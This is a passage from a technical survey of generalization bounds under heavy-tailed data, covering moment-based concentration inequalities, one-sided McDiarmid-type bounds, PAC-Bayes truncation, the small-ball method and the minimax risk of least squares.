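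The squared loss is not Lipschitz, but Maurer and Pontil handle it for sub-Gaussian data in their application to principal component analysis. Principal component analysis looks for a low-dimensional subspace close to the data, as measured by the squared distance from each point to the subspace. The squared distance is linear in the products XⱼXₖ, which are sub-exponential because the coordinates are sub-Gaussian. They apply their inequality to these products and obtain a bound of order 1/√n for all subspaces at once. The same approach works for least squares with bounded weights, since (⟨w, X⟩ − Y)² is linear in the pairwise products of the coordinates of X and Y.

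### Beyond the moment generating function

Chernoff's method cannot go further, because for heavier tails the moment generating function is infinite. Li and Liu replace the exponential with powers. They show that for every p ≥ 1

( E|g − E g|^p )^(1/p) ≤ 2 ( E|Σₖ sup gₖ|^p )^(1/p),

where the supremum runs over the positions of the points held fixed. The right-hand side is a moment of a sum of independent variables, for which the literature has good bounds. Markov's inequality then limits the probability of exceeding t to the p-th moment of g − E g divided by t^p. If all moments exist, p can grow with t, and the result is again an exponential tail.

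Li and Liu mainly apply their result to variables with P(|W| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/b)^α), called weak-exponential or sub-Weibull. The case α = 2 is sub-Gaussian and α = 1 is sub-exponential; the cube of a normal variable has α = 2/3. For α ≤ 1, g has a tail like a normal variable's for moderate t and a tail of order exp(−c t^α / log(n + 1)) for large t. The normal part has the form exp(−t²/(709 Σσₖ²)), where σₖ² bounds the variance of gₖ. For the average of 10,000 draws with variance 1, this gives a deviation of 0.57 at δ = 1%, about twenty times too large. They also derive a Rademacher bound and a regression bound for weak-exponential data, again for Lipschitz losses. They call the supremum inside the sum a major weakness because it still requires some boundedness, a requirement that a Lipschitz condition like Kontorovich's removes.

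If only finitely many moments exist, p cannot grow, and a polynomial term appears. Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, assume that replacing zᵢ by zᵢ′ changes g by at most Hᵢ(zᵢ, zᵢ′), and that the Hᵢ have a finite p-th moment for some p ≥ 2. Then

P( |g − E g| > t ) ≤ c₁ Σᵢ E Hᵢ^p / t^p + 2 exp( −c₂ t² / Σᵢ E Hᵢ² ),

with constants that depend only on p. Li and Liu state an inequality of the same form in terms of the gₖ. They describe its moment condition as covering infinite variance, but a finite moment of order 2 or more rules that out. *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces* (2025) gives another variant, for vector-valued functions, by a martingale argument in the style of McDiarmid's original proof.

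The two terms correspond to two ways a sample average can be far from the true mean. Many small errors can fall in the same direction, which is exponentially unlikely, or one point can be so extreme that it moves the average by itself. For an average of draws with a finite third moment, and with all constants set to one, the normal term gives a deviation of √(log(1/δ)/n) and the polynomial term gives n^(−2/3) δ^(−1/3). At n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, these are 0.021 and 0.010, so the normal term is larger. At δ = one in a million, the polynomial term is larger, at 0.22 against 0.037, though still far below the 10 that Chebyshev's inequality would give.

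For p between 1 and 2, Lei and colleagues prove a companion inequality without the Gaussian term. They check it on a single draw from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance, and recover the true tail of order t⁻².

### Stability under moments

Kontorovich and Lei et al. wanted these inequalities mainly to study algorithmic stability. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training point barely changes the losses of the trained model. The classical theory requires this change to be at most a constant η, and bounds the gap between risk and average training loss without measuring the richness of F.

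Lei and colleagues allow a random change. They require that replacing zᵢ by zᵢ′ alter the loss at any test point by at most η H(zᵢ, zᵢ′), and that moving the test point from z to z′ alter the loss by at most η′ G(z, z′), where H and G have finite p-th moments. With probability at least 1 − δ the gap between risk and average loss is then at most of order

η + ( η√n + η′/√n ) √log(1/δ) + ( η n^(1/p) + η′ n^(−(1−1/p)) ) δ^(−1/p).

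Under the moment condition, the η√n term vanishes only if η falls faster than 1/√n. The best bound under bounded stability, from Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, has η log n instead, so η only needs to fall faster than 1/log n. An algorithm with η of order n^(−1/3) therefore has a guarantee under bounded stability but not under the moment condition.

They test the shape of the tail on ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The simulated data have five features, and the noise is the difference of two Pareto variables with tail index 2.2 or 4.4. From 50,000 samples of 500 or 1,000 points, they estimate how many times more likely a gap above y is than a gap above 1.5y. For a normal tail, this ratio would grow without limit as y increases. In the simulations, it rises at first and then settles near 1.5 raised to half the tail index, which is about 1.6 for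 index 2.2 and 2.4 for index 4.4. A power tail with half the index of the noise would produce the same ratios.

This is good evidence that the polynomial term is real, but weaker evidence for the theorem. With index 2.2, the squared loss has finite moments only of order below 1.1, while the theorem requires p ≥ 2. Ridge regression with the squared loss also fails the stability condition, taken literally. Swapping training points changes the loss at a test point by the change in prediction multiplied by a factor that contains the test response. If responses are unbounded, no function of the swapped training points alone can bound this change. The same problem arises for any linear predictor whose test features are unbounded. *Stability and Generalization of Nonconvex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) covers moments of order between 1 and 2, but for the gap between the gradients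 of risk and average loss, not between their values.

### Why one direction is easier

All the heavy-tailed inequalities so far limit deviations in both directions, and as a result their bounds grow as a power of 1/δ. A guarantee on the risk of a trained model only requires that the average loss not fall far below the risk. If the average lies above the risk, the model is better than its average loss suggests. Since losses are non-negative, a single extreme point can raise the average without limit but can never lower it much.

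Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, used this for averages. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice extended the result to general functions in October 2026, in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*. Let Dₖ be the most that g could still rise if one replaced the k-th point and kept the others. Dₖ is never negative. Suppose that, for some p between 1 and 2, the p-th moments of the Dₖ, taken over the k-th point alone, add up to at most V wherever the other points lie. Then

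P( g − E g ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −((p−1)/p) t^(p/(p−1)) / V^(1/(p−1)) ).

This bound is exponential even if g has infinite variance. Chernoff's method works again because g is bounded above, which makes E exp(λg) finite for positive λ no matter how heavy the lower tail is. The proof uses the inequality exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p for u ≥ 0. Setting u = λDₖ bounds the contribution of one point by λ^p/p times the p-th moment of Dₖ. A new inequality for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, then makes it possible to add the contributions of all n points.

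Applied to the largest gap Z, the condition becomes simple. Fix all points but the k-th, choose the replacement that makes the gap largest, and let f be the predictor that attains it. Putting the original point back lowers the gap of f by at most its loss there divided by n, so Dₖ is at most ℓ_f(Xₖ, Yₖ)/n. Since f does not depend on the k-th point, V is at most m_p n^(1−p), where m_p is the largest p-th moment of the loss of any predictor in the class. With symmetrisation for the mean, every predictor satisfies

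R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 ℜₙ(ℓ∘F) + m_p^(1/p) ( (p/(p−1)) log(1/δ) / n )^((p−1)/p)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For p = 2, m₂ = 1 and n = 10,000, the last term is 0.030 at δ = 1% and 0.043 at δ = 0.01%. These values are as good as those for a normal sample.

The bound limits the risk of the model at hand, which may be all a user needs, but it does not show that ERM is close to the best predictor. The excess risk also contains R̂(f*) − R(f*), the amount by which the average loss of f* on the sample exceeds its expected loss, and a single extreme point can make this term arbitrarily large. A high-probability bound on the excess risk must therefore control the upper tail in some other way. The Rademacher term must also be bounded separately, because a finite m_p does not make it small.

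### From feature tails to loss tails

Applying such a theorem requires translating a condition on the features into one on the loss. If the features have tail index β and the response has a tail no heavier, the error of a linear predictor generally also has tail index β. A Lipschitz loss grows at most in proportion to the error, so it has finite moments of every order below β. Squaring the error halves the tail index, so the squared loss has finite moments only of orders below β/2.

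When the p-th moment is finite, for p up to 2, general bounds decrease like n^(−(p−1)/p). The table shows the limiting rate for both losses and the sample size at which this rate reaches 0.01, with constants set to one.

| Tail index β | Squared loss: limiting rate | Sample size | Lipschitz loss: limiting rate | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none (infinite risk) | – | n^(−1/3) | 1 million |
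| 2.5 | n^(−1/5) | 10 billion | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 1 million | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

The bounds approach the squared-loss rates but do not quite reach them, because the squared loss has an infinite moment of order β/2. At β = 3, its p-th moment is finite only for p < 1.5, so the rate is somewhat slower than n^(−1/3). The Lipschitz loss has a finite second moment at β = 3 and attains n^(−1/2). At β = 1.5, the Lipschitz rate also falls just short of its limit.

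These conditions must hold for every predictor in the class, not just f*. If Y = ⟨w, X⟩ + W with normal noise W, the loss of f* has light tails whatever the distribution of the features. But a predictor with different weights v has error ⟨w − v, X⟩ + W, so one heavy-tailed feature is enough to make the moment conditions fail for the class.

### Bounds from moments of the loss alone

Another line of work truncates the loss at a threshold and controls the part above it. It developed around PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a learner that outputs a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor. The user fixes a prior distribution before seeing the data, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the output from the prior replaces the complexity of the class in the bound. For losses between 0 and 1, the generalization gap is at most about √((D + log(√n/δ))/(2n)).

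Alquier, in a doctoral thesis of 2006, extended such bounds to unbounded losses by truncation. Write the loss as

ℓ = min(ℓ, M) + max(ℓ − M, 0).

The first part lies between 0 and M, so a theorem for bounded losses applies to it, with an error term of order M C/n, where C is D plus a logarithmic term in n and 1/δ. The mean of the second part is the integral of P(ℓ > t) from M to infinity, which is at most m_p M^(1−p)/(p−1) by Markov's inequality. Raising M increases the error term for the first part and lowers the bound on the second. Alquier took M = √n, which gives the rate 1/√n whenever a second moment exists.

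Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, choose M to balance the two costs. The best value is M = (m_p n/C)^(1/p), and together the costs come to

m_p^(1/p) (p/(p−1)) (C/n)^((p−1)/p).

This falls like 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows. It is not quite a bound on the gap, because the theorem they use for bounded losses multiplies the training loss by a factor κ₁ above 1. In the simplest setting, κ₁ and the factor in front of C are both 1.58. Lowering κ₁ to 1.05 raises the factor in front of C to 10. The faster rates are therefore useful mainly when the training loss is close to zero. They also propose discarding losses above M instead of capping them. Their formula for the discarded part omits a term M P(ℓ > M), which by Markov's inequality changes the constants but not the rate.

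For losses with variance at most σ², their method gives a bound that depends on log(1/δ), whereas earlier PAC-Bayes bounds depend on a power of 1/δ. In their example, σ² = 1, n = 10,000, the training loss is 0.025, and the chi-squared divergence of the output from the prior is 200. At δ = 2.5%, their bound on the risk is about 0.17 and the best earlier bound is about 0.26. At δ = 0.01%, the values are 0.19 and 3.8. As before, the improvement is possible because the bound only has to guard against the average training loss falling too far below the risk, and capping the training losses can only lower that average.

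Aminian's theorems assume even less, only a finite moment of order 1 + e, with e between 0 and 1. They give uniform, PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic bounds of order n^(−e/(1+e)), which is the rate above with p = 1 + e. The uniform bounds are for finite classes. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri had already proved uniform bounds for moments of order between 1 and 2 in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013). Information-theoretic bounds limit the average gap over samples and replace D by the mutual information between sample and output. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) obtains the same exponent for these bounds. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (2026) points out that with a first moment alone, no rate that is a power of n holds universally.

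This agreement follows from the size of the largest loss. The largest of n losses with tail index 1.5 is of order n^(2/3) and contributes n^(−1/3) to the average. If a sample contains no loss of this size, its average is too low by the same order. Therefore, no theorem can establish a faster rate for the plain average of such losses.

If a fixed predictor's error has a random sign and a size that follows the Pareto distribution with index 3, its squared loss has mean 3 and p-th moment 3/(3 − 2p) for p < 1.5. With n = 10,000, δ = 1% and the best choice of p, the one-sided inequality bounds the risk by the average loss plus 1.07. For the same error, McDiarmid's inequality with a cut-off at the one-in-a-million level added about 150. With a million points, the one-sided inequality adds 0.30, so a hundred times more data reduces the added term by a factor of only 3.6. For the absolute loss, which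 has mean 1.5 and second moment 3, it adds 0.053 with 10,000 points and 0.0053 with a million. All these figures assume a known bound on the moments, and a sample cannot reliably provide one when the tail is heavy.

### What the general bounds give up

For least squares, a slow rate for the gap does not imply a slow rate for the excess risk. Suppose a single feature X has the same Pareto distribution and random sign, and Y = wX + W, where the noise W is independent of X with mean zero and variance σ². The least-squares weight differs from w by Σ XᵢWᵢ / Σ Xᵢ². Given the features, the mean square of this error is σ²/Σ Xᵢ², which is at most σ²/n because |X| is never below 1. The excess risk is the squared error of the weight times E X² = 3, so its average is at most 3σ²/n. With σ = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.0003, even though the general bounds for β = 3 guarantee only a rate slower than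 n^(−1/3).

The general bounds treat each predictor's loss as an arbitrary non-negative variable and limit how far its average can be from its mean, but ERM only compares predictors with one another. An extreme feature value increases the term (f − f*)² in the excess loss, which does no harm because it makes a wrong predictor easier to rule out. Mendelson's argument requires a lower bound on the average of this term, and heavy tails hardly affect that bound.

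*Fast learning rates with heavy-tailed losses* (2016) gives a general theory of fast rates that does use differences. It assumes a version of Bernstein's condition, which bounds the second moment of the excess loss by a power of the excess risk, and obtains rates that can approach 1/n when the loss has many finite moments. But the second moment of the excess loss includes the mean of (f − f*)⁴. For linear predictors, this requires the features to have a finite fourth moment, so the condition fails at β = 3, even though least squares attains the rate 1/n in the example above.

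## Least squares with heavy-tailed features (2011 to 2023)

In the example with one Pareto feature, least squares had an excess risk of order 1/n, although the general theorems for heavy-tailed losses give much weaker bounds. To extend this result to many features and to nonlinear classes, statisticians bounded the two parts of the excess squared loss separately. They began with sub-Gaussian data, for which both parts are easy to bound.

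### The sub-Gaussian benchmark

In *Learning subgaussian classes*, Lecué and Mendelson (2016) prove that ERM with the squared loss is optimal, in a sense they specify, for convex classes and sub-Gaussian data. They had presented most of the results in May 2011, before the tools for heavier tails existed.

They require a single constant A such that, for any two predictors f and h in F (either may also be zero), the sub-Gaussian norm of f(X) − h(X) is at most A times its root mean square. A can be large even when the features are bounded. For example, it grows with d when X has length √d and points along a random coordinate axis. The noise ξ = f*(X) − Y must have sub-Gaussian norm at most σ, and it may depend on X.

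The bound uses two radii. Assign to each difference f − h a normal variable, so that these variables have the same covariances as the differences themselves, and let G(s) be the expected maximum over all differences of size at most s. Then r_Q is the smallest r for which G(r) ≤ c₁ r√n, and r_M is the smallest s for which G(s) ≤ c₂ s²√n/σ. ERM satisfies

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ max( r_M², r_Q² )

with probability at least 1 − 6 exp(−c₃ n min(r_M²/σ², 1)), where the constants depend only on A. The radius r_Q does not involve the noise. It measures how far apart two predictors can be when the sample barely distinguishes them. The radius r_M grows with σ and measures how far the noise can lead the learner astray.

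For linear predictors with d uncorrelated features of variance 1, G(s) is at most s√d. The condition for r_Q then holds at every r once n exceeds a constant times d, so r_Q = 0. The condition for r_M gives r_M² of order σ²d/n, so the excess risk is also of this order, except with probability exponentially small in d.

To show that this is optimal, Lecué and Mendelson consider responses Y = f(X) + W, where f can be any member of F and W is independent normal noise with variance σ². If a procedure keeps its excess risk below ε with probability 1 − δ for every such f, then

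ε ≥ min( c σ² log(1/δ)/n, diam(F)²/4 ),

where diam(F) is the largest distance between two predictors in F. With δ = exp(−d), the first of these quantities is of order σ²d/n, which matches the upper bound in the linear example. In general, when the noise dominates, no procedure as accurate as this bound can have a failure probability smaller than that of ERM, apart from the constant in the exponent. ERM loses this property under heavier tails.

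At moderate confidence, say 50%, the proof of optimality needs an additional regularity condition on the class. For small noise, the lower bound uses the version space, the set of all predictors that agree with f on every sample point. For any procedure, there is some f in F such that, with probability at least one half, the estimate is off by at least a quarter of the version space's diameter. The upper bound may be loose when the noise is small, since r_Q is only an upper estimate of this diameter.

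Their proof shows that, for every predictor with excess risk above the bound, the average excess loss on the sample is between 0.5 and 1.5 times its mean. ERM's average excess loss on the sample is never positive, so ERM cannot return such a predictor. Lecué and Mendelson remark that this argument uses only the lower limit, 0.5 times the mean.

### The small-ball method

Mendelson builds his treatment of heavy tails on that lower half. Write h = f − f* and ξᵢ = f*(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ. Averaged over the sample, the earlier expansion of the excess loss becomes

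(1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ)² + (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ h(Xᵢ).

The left-hand sum is the quadratic term and the right-hand sum is the multiplier term. If the total is positive for every predictor at distance r or more from f*, ERM returns a predictor closer than r. It is therefore enough to bound the quadratic term from below and the size of the multiplier term from above.

His example of a variable Z shows how much easier it is to bound an average from below than from both sides. Let |Z| equal 2√n with probability 1/n² and 1 otherwise. Its mean square is 1 + 4/n − 1/n², and its L4–L2 constant is below 3. With n = 10,000, the large value is 200, and about one in 10,000 samples of size n contains it. In such a sample the average of Z² is about 5, five times the true mean. A two-sided estimate that keeps the average within 50% of its mean therefore fails with probability of order 1/n, and no proof can make this exponentially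 small. The lower estimate never fails here, because Z² is at least 1 and the large value only raises the average.

For a single h, the small-ball condition gives the lower bound almost immediately. Each sample point has a chance of at least ρ that |h(Xᵢ)| is κ‖h‖ or more. The number of such points falls below ρn/2 with a probability that is exponentially small in ρn. Otherwise

(1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ)² ≥ (ρκ²/2) ‖h‖².

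For normally distributed features and κ = 1/2, ρ is 0.62 and the factor ρκ²/2 is 0.077. With 1,000 points, the failure probability is below 10⁻³³.

ERM can choose any predictor in the class, so the bound must hold for all h at once. Koltchinskii and Mendelson (2013), in *Bounding the smallest singular value of a random matrix without concentration*, achieve this by smoothing the count. In place of the indicator that |h(Xᵢ)| exceeds the threshold, they use a ramp that is 0 below κ‖h‖/2, rises in a straight line, and equals 1 from κ‖h‖ onwards. The ramp takes values between 0 and 1 and has a limited slope once the differences have been scaled to size 1. McDiarmid's inequality and contraction therefore both apply to it, however heavy the tails of h are. If the Rademacher complexity of the scaled differences is at most κρ/32, then with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−ρ²n/8) every h in the class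 satisfies

(1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ)² ≥ (ρκ²/8) ‖h‖².

The method therefore still uses concentration, but for counts instead of squares. Mendelson makes the same point when he explains that his title means learning is possible even when concentration is false.

In a convex class, the complexity condition is easier to satisfy farther from f*. Let r_Q now be the smallest r at which the local Rademacher complexity ℜₙ(F; r) is at most a small constant times r. The lower bound then holds for all predictors farther from f* than r_Q.

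The multiplier term can be negative only through sampling error, because convexity gives E ξh ≥ 0. If E ξh were negative, a small step from f* towards f would reduce the risk. Let r_M be the smallest s for which, with probability 1 − δ, this sampling error is at most a small constant times s² for all predictors within s of f*. Because the multipliers ξᵢ stay in the calculation, r_M shrinks as the noise decreases.

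*Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* shows with convenient constants how the two estimates combine. Suppose that beyond both radii the quadratic term is at least ‖h‖²/2 and the sampling error in the average of ξᵢh(Xᵢ) is below ‖h‖²/4. This error enters with a factor of 2, so the average excess loss exceeds ‖h‖²/2 − 2‖h‖²/4 = 0, and ERM stays within max(r_M, r_Q) of f*. Mendelson's theorem, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−ρ²n/2), has smaller constants in the definitions of the radii and an additional factor of 2 in the result.

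Consider again d uncorrelated features with variance 1, now with noise independent of the features. ℜₙ(F; r) is at most r√(d/n), so r_Q = 0 once n exceeds a constant times d. The largest multiplier term within distance s is s times the length of (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢXᵢ. This length has mean square σ²d/n, so by Markov's inequality it is at most σ√(d/(nδ)) with probability 1 − δ. Setting s σ√(d/(nδ)) equal to a constant times s² gives a squared error of order σ²d/(nδ). Beyond the small-ball condition, the calculation uses only the variances of the features and the noise, so neither needs a finite fourth moment, a finite moment generating function or a bound.

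*Performance of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation* (2014) works out this case for all linear combinations of d given functions. The theorem, which Saumard (2016) restates in *On optimality of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, requires n ≥ 160,000 d/ρ² and noise that is either independent of the features or bounded by σ. With probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−ρ²n/4), the excess risk is then at most

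( 16/(ρκ²) )² σ²d/(nδ).

For normal features and κ = 1/2, the leading factor is about 11,000 and the theorem needs about 420,000 points per feature. The rate in n and d is right, but the constants are far too large for practical use.

Heavy-tailed features often satisfy the small-ball condition with good constants. By a lemma of Mendelson's, the condition holds if the root mean square of every difference is at most a fixed multiple of its mean absolute value. If the coordinates of X are independent copies of one variable with mean zero, it is enough to check that variable. For example, a Pareto variable of index 3 with a random sign has mean absolute value 1.5 and root mean square 1.73, a ratio of 1.15. Independent features of this kind therefore satisfy the condition with constants that do not depend on d, even though their fourth moments are infinite.

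### The smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance

For linear predictors, the lower bound on the quadratic term is a statement about a matrix. Rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated with mean square 1, and let Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ XᵢXᵢᵀ be the sample covariance matrix. In direction u, the average of ⟨u, Xᵢ⟩² is uᵀΣ̂u, and its smallest value over all u of length 1 is the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of Σ̂. Least squares has the closed form

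ŵ − w* = −Σ̂⁻¹ (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢXᵢ,

so its excess risk is at most ‖(1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢXᵢ‖² / λ_min². A single huge feature vector cannot lower λ_min, since it adds a non-negative amount in every direction.

Heavy tails affect the largest eigenvalue more than the smallest. For matrices with independent entries of mean zero, variance 1 and finite fourth moment, the Bai–Yin theorem gives the limits of both eigenvalues as d and n grow with d/n tending to γ. The smallest tends to (1 − √γ)² and the largest to (1 + √γ)², which are 0.47 and 1.73 for γ = 0.1. Without a finite fourth moment, the largest eigenvalue grows without limit. Koltchinskii and Mendelson argue that earlier work, which bounded both eigenvalues together, gave a misleading picture of the conditions needed to bound the smallest one.

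They suppose that P(|⟨u, X⟩| > t) ≤ C t^(−β) in every direction. With high probability the square root of λ_min is then at least 1 minus a constant times

- √(d/n) if β > 4,
- √(d/n) (log(n/d))^(3/2) if β = 4,
- ((d/n) log(n/d))^((β−2)/β) if 2 < β < 4.

With d = 10, n = 10,000 and all constants set to one, the shortfall is 0.03 for β > 4 and 0.19 for β = 3. For β > 4, the shortfall has the same order as in the Bai–Yin theorem. Under the weaker assumption that the root mean square of ⟨u, X⟩ is at most a fixed multiple of its mean absolute value, λ_min exceeds a positive constant once n exceeds a constant times d, except with probability exponentially small in n.

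The average of ⟨u, Xᵢ⟩² equals the integral over t of 2t times the share of sample points with |⟨u, Xᵢ⟩| > t. Stopping the integral at some level gives a lower bound on the average that doesn't depend on how far the extreme values exceed that level. The proof of the sharper bounds uses this lower bound. A refinement of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem then shows that, below the cut-off, the frequencies of the events |⟨u, X⟩| > t are close to their probabilities, uniformly over u and t. Heavier tails weaken the result because they put more of the mean square above the cut-off.

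Oliveira (2013), in *The lower tail of random quadratic forms*, gives explicit constants under norm equivalence. If the features have L4–L2 constant L, then with probability at least 1 − δ

λ_min ≥ 1 − 7L² √( (d + 2 log(2/δ)) / n ).

For ten standard normal features, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.45. At δ = one in a million, it is still 0.24. For ten independent t-distributed features with five degrees of freedom, L² is 3, compared with 1.73 for the normal features, and the bound at δ = 1% is only 0.05.

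For a fixed direction, the result follows from the inequality for exp(−u) behind the one-sided bounds on the risk, with p = 2. The usual extension to all directions, which checks a fine grid and bounds the change between neighbouring grid points, requires upper bounds that heavy tails rule out. Oliveira instead averages uᵀΣ̂u over small, normally distributed perturbations of u. He controls these averages for all u simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes argument, then shows that averaging changes uᵀΣ̂u little. His condition has the advantage that multiplying X by an independent random scalar only multiplies L by the scalar's L4–L2 constant, whereas even a normal multiplier can make the corresponding upper bound fail.

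He applies this to least squares without assuming that the true relationship is linear. If the products of noise and features have at least four finite moments, then with independent noise the excess risk is at most a factor close to 1 times σ²d/n, plus a term of order σ² log(1/δ)/n. With four moments, the theorem covers values of δ down to order 1/n. It appears to be the first bound of the right order that assumes only finitely many moments of X and Y. (The printed sample-size condition has L⁴ in the denominator, but the eigenvalue bound requires it in the numerator.)

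El Hanchi and Erdogdu (2023), in *Optimal Excess Risk Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization on p-Norm Linear Regression*, combine Oliveira's eigenvalue bound with the argument about the quadratic and multiplier terms. If

n ≥ 196 L⁴ (d + 2 log(4/δ)),

then for independent noise the excess risk is at most 32σ²d/(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten normal features and δ = 10%, the theorem requires about 10,200 points, compared with more than four million for the theorem that uses the small-ball constants. Its bound is 320 times σ²d/n, of which a factor of 10 comes from δ and a factor of 32 from the theorem's own constant.

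Without noise, moments become irrelevant. If Y = ⟨w*, X⟩, least squares can miss w* only if some non-zero vector is orthogonal to every sample point. Let p₀ be the largest probability, over all non-zero u, that ⟨u, X⟩ = 0. El Hanchi and Erdogdu show that for n ≥ d the chance of missing w* is at most

(n choose d−1) · p₀^(n−d+1).

If X has a density, p₀ is 0, and d points determine the weights exactly, however heavy the tails are. If X consists of ten random signs, p₀ is 1/2, because two signs agree half the time. The probability that 100 points fail to determine the weights is then below 10⁻¹⁵.

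They also study the loss |error|^p for other values of p > 1. The split into a quadratic and a multiplier term is then no longer exact, and for p > 2 the curvature of the loss vanishes where the error is zero. Their bound for p > 2 has a leading term of the same order in n and δ, plus a term that shrinks faster with n. This bound requires a moment condition on the features weighted by a power of the best predictor's error.

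### The exact risk of a well-specified model

If the mean of Y given X really is linear, one can calculate the risk of least squares without losing any constants. Mourtada (2020), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, fixes the distribution of the features and the noise level σ, lets the true weights be arbitrary, and asks for the smallest worst-case average excess risk that any estimator can achieve. This is the minimax risk. Provided that n ≥ d and no non-zero combination of the features equals zero with positive probability, it is

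(σ²/n) E trace(Σ̂⁻¹),

for features rescaled as above. Least squares attains it for every such distribution. To prove that nothing does better, he draws the true weights from a normal distribution, for which ridge regression is the best estimator, and lets the variance of that distribution grow. The penalty in ridge regression then vanishes, leaving least squares.

For any feature distribution, the minimax risk is at least

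σ²d/(n − d + 1),

and for normal features with mean zero it equals

σ²d/(n − d − 1).

With d = 100 and n = 1,000, these are 0.1110σ² and 0.1112σ², so no feature distribution, bounded or not, can improve on normal features by more than about 0.2% here. For the single Pareto feature, the lower bound is σ²/n, so the earlier upper bound of 3σ²/n was at most three times the true value.

From the proof of the lower bound, we can also see why some features are harder. The leverage of a sample point, which lies between 0 and 1, is the rate at which its fitted value changes with its own response. If ℓ is the leverage of one point among n + 1, the minimax risk equals σ² E[ℓ/(1 − ℓ)]. The mean of ℓ is always d/(n + 1), about 0.1 in the numerical example. Because ℓ/(1 − ℓ) curves upwards, unequal leverages raise its average. If all points have leverage 0.1, the average is 0.111. If half have leverage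 0.2 and half have almost none, it is 0.125. Heavy-tailed features tend to produce unequal leverages, because points far from the rest have high leverage.

The average risk is far more sensitive to rare events than a high-probability bound is. Suppose two of the features are independent random signs. With probability 2⁻ⁿ they agree at every sample point, and the data then do not determine how to divide their joint effect between them. At n = 1,000 this probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹. But the true weights can be arbitrarily large, and so can the resulting error, which makes the minimax risk infinite.

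Mourtada's upper bounds therefore need a stronger small-ball condition than Mendelson's. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and α between 0 and 1 such that

P( |⟨u, X⟩| ≤ t ) ≤ (Ct)^α for every u of length 1 and every t > 0.

Unlike Mendelson's version, which concerns a single threshold, this one covers all thresholds down to zero. Averaging 1/λ_min requires bounding the probability that λ_min ≤ t for arbitrarily small t. Oliveira's bound becomes negative when δ is small enough, so it can't be used for this. Even for the best-behaved features in two or more dimensions, the probability that λ_min ≤ t is at least (ct)^(n/2).

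Under the stronger condition, the minimax risk is of order σ²d/n with no assumption on the upper tails beyond a finite second moment. The constant is again large. For normal features, where one can take C = α = 1, the bound is about 130,000 times σ²d/n. Adding a condition on the fourth moment of the length of X reduces the leading factor to 1 when d is small compared with n. This result also holds when the true relationship is nonlinear, as long as the mean squared error of the best linear predictor, given X, never exceeds σ².

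### Constants that grow with the dimension

All these theorems give a rate of order σ²d/n if κ, ρ or L does not depend on d. Saumard examines whether this condition holds for families of functions commonly used in regression. The simplest case is a histogram with d equal bins. The predictor is constant on each bin, and least squares sets it to the average response there. Each bin contains about n/d points, so its average has a squared error of about σ²d/n, which is also the overall excess risk.

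The function that equals 1 on one bin and 0 elsewhere is nonzero with probability 1/d. Hence ρ is at most 1/d, and κ is at most 1 because the class contains the constant functions. The small-ball theorem then gives a bound of at least 256σ²d³/(nδ), which is too large by a factor of order d². Saumard obtains the same order for piecewise polynomials and for wavelets with limited support, because these classes also contain functions concentrated on a small part of the input range. For all of these classes, with bounded noise, the true excess risk concentrates around σ²d/n.

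Saumard finds a similar problem for sines and cosines, although each is spread over the whole range. Some combinations of them have a high, narrow peak and are small elsewhere. For fixed κ, this forces ρ below a constant times d^(−3/4), so the theorem gives at best d^(5/2)/n. The true rate is again d/n. Under a smoothness condition on the true regression function, he recovers this rate by applying the small-ball argument only to the directions that matter, in which the constants do not deteriorate. He proves that ρ falls with d at a rate between d⁻¹ and d^(−3/4) for this class, but the exact rate is an open question.

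The fourth-moment theorem works better for histograms. Rescaled bin indicators form the vector of length √d along a random axis, for which L⁴ = d. This raises the required sample size but leaves the error bound at 32σ²d/(nδ). The table compares the requirements for d = 100 and δ = 1%, using κ = 1/2 for normal features. The last column gives a number of points that is enough to determine all weights with at least 99% probability.

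| Features | Small-ball theorem | Fourth-moment theorem | Enough to determine the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 42 million | 66,000 | 100 |
| Histogram indicators | at least 160 billion | 2.2 million | 921 |

Both theorems require far more points for the histogram indicators than for the normal features, even though the indicators are bounded. A bounded feature that is usually zero affects both conditions much like a heavy-tailed one does.

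### Constrained least squares on bounded data

For histograms, the large constants are a weakness of the proof, since least squares itself performs well. *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors* (Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) shows that large constants can also reflect a real loss of accuracy. The features satisfy ‖X‖ ≤ r, the responses |Y| ≤ m, and the estimator is ERM over linear predictors with weights of length at most b. The class is convex and bounded and the loss is squared, which theorists usually consider the favourable case.

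For large n, a lower bound due to Ohad Shamir states that any estimator that returns a member of this class has, for some such distribution, an average excess risk of at least order

dm²/n + r²b²/n.

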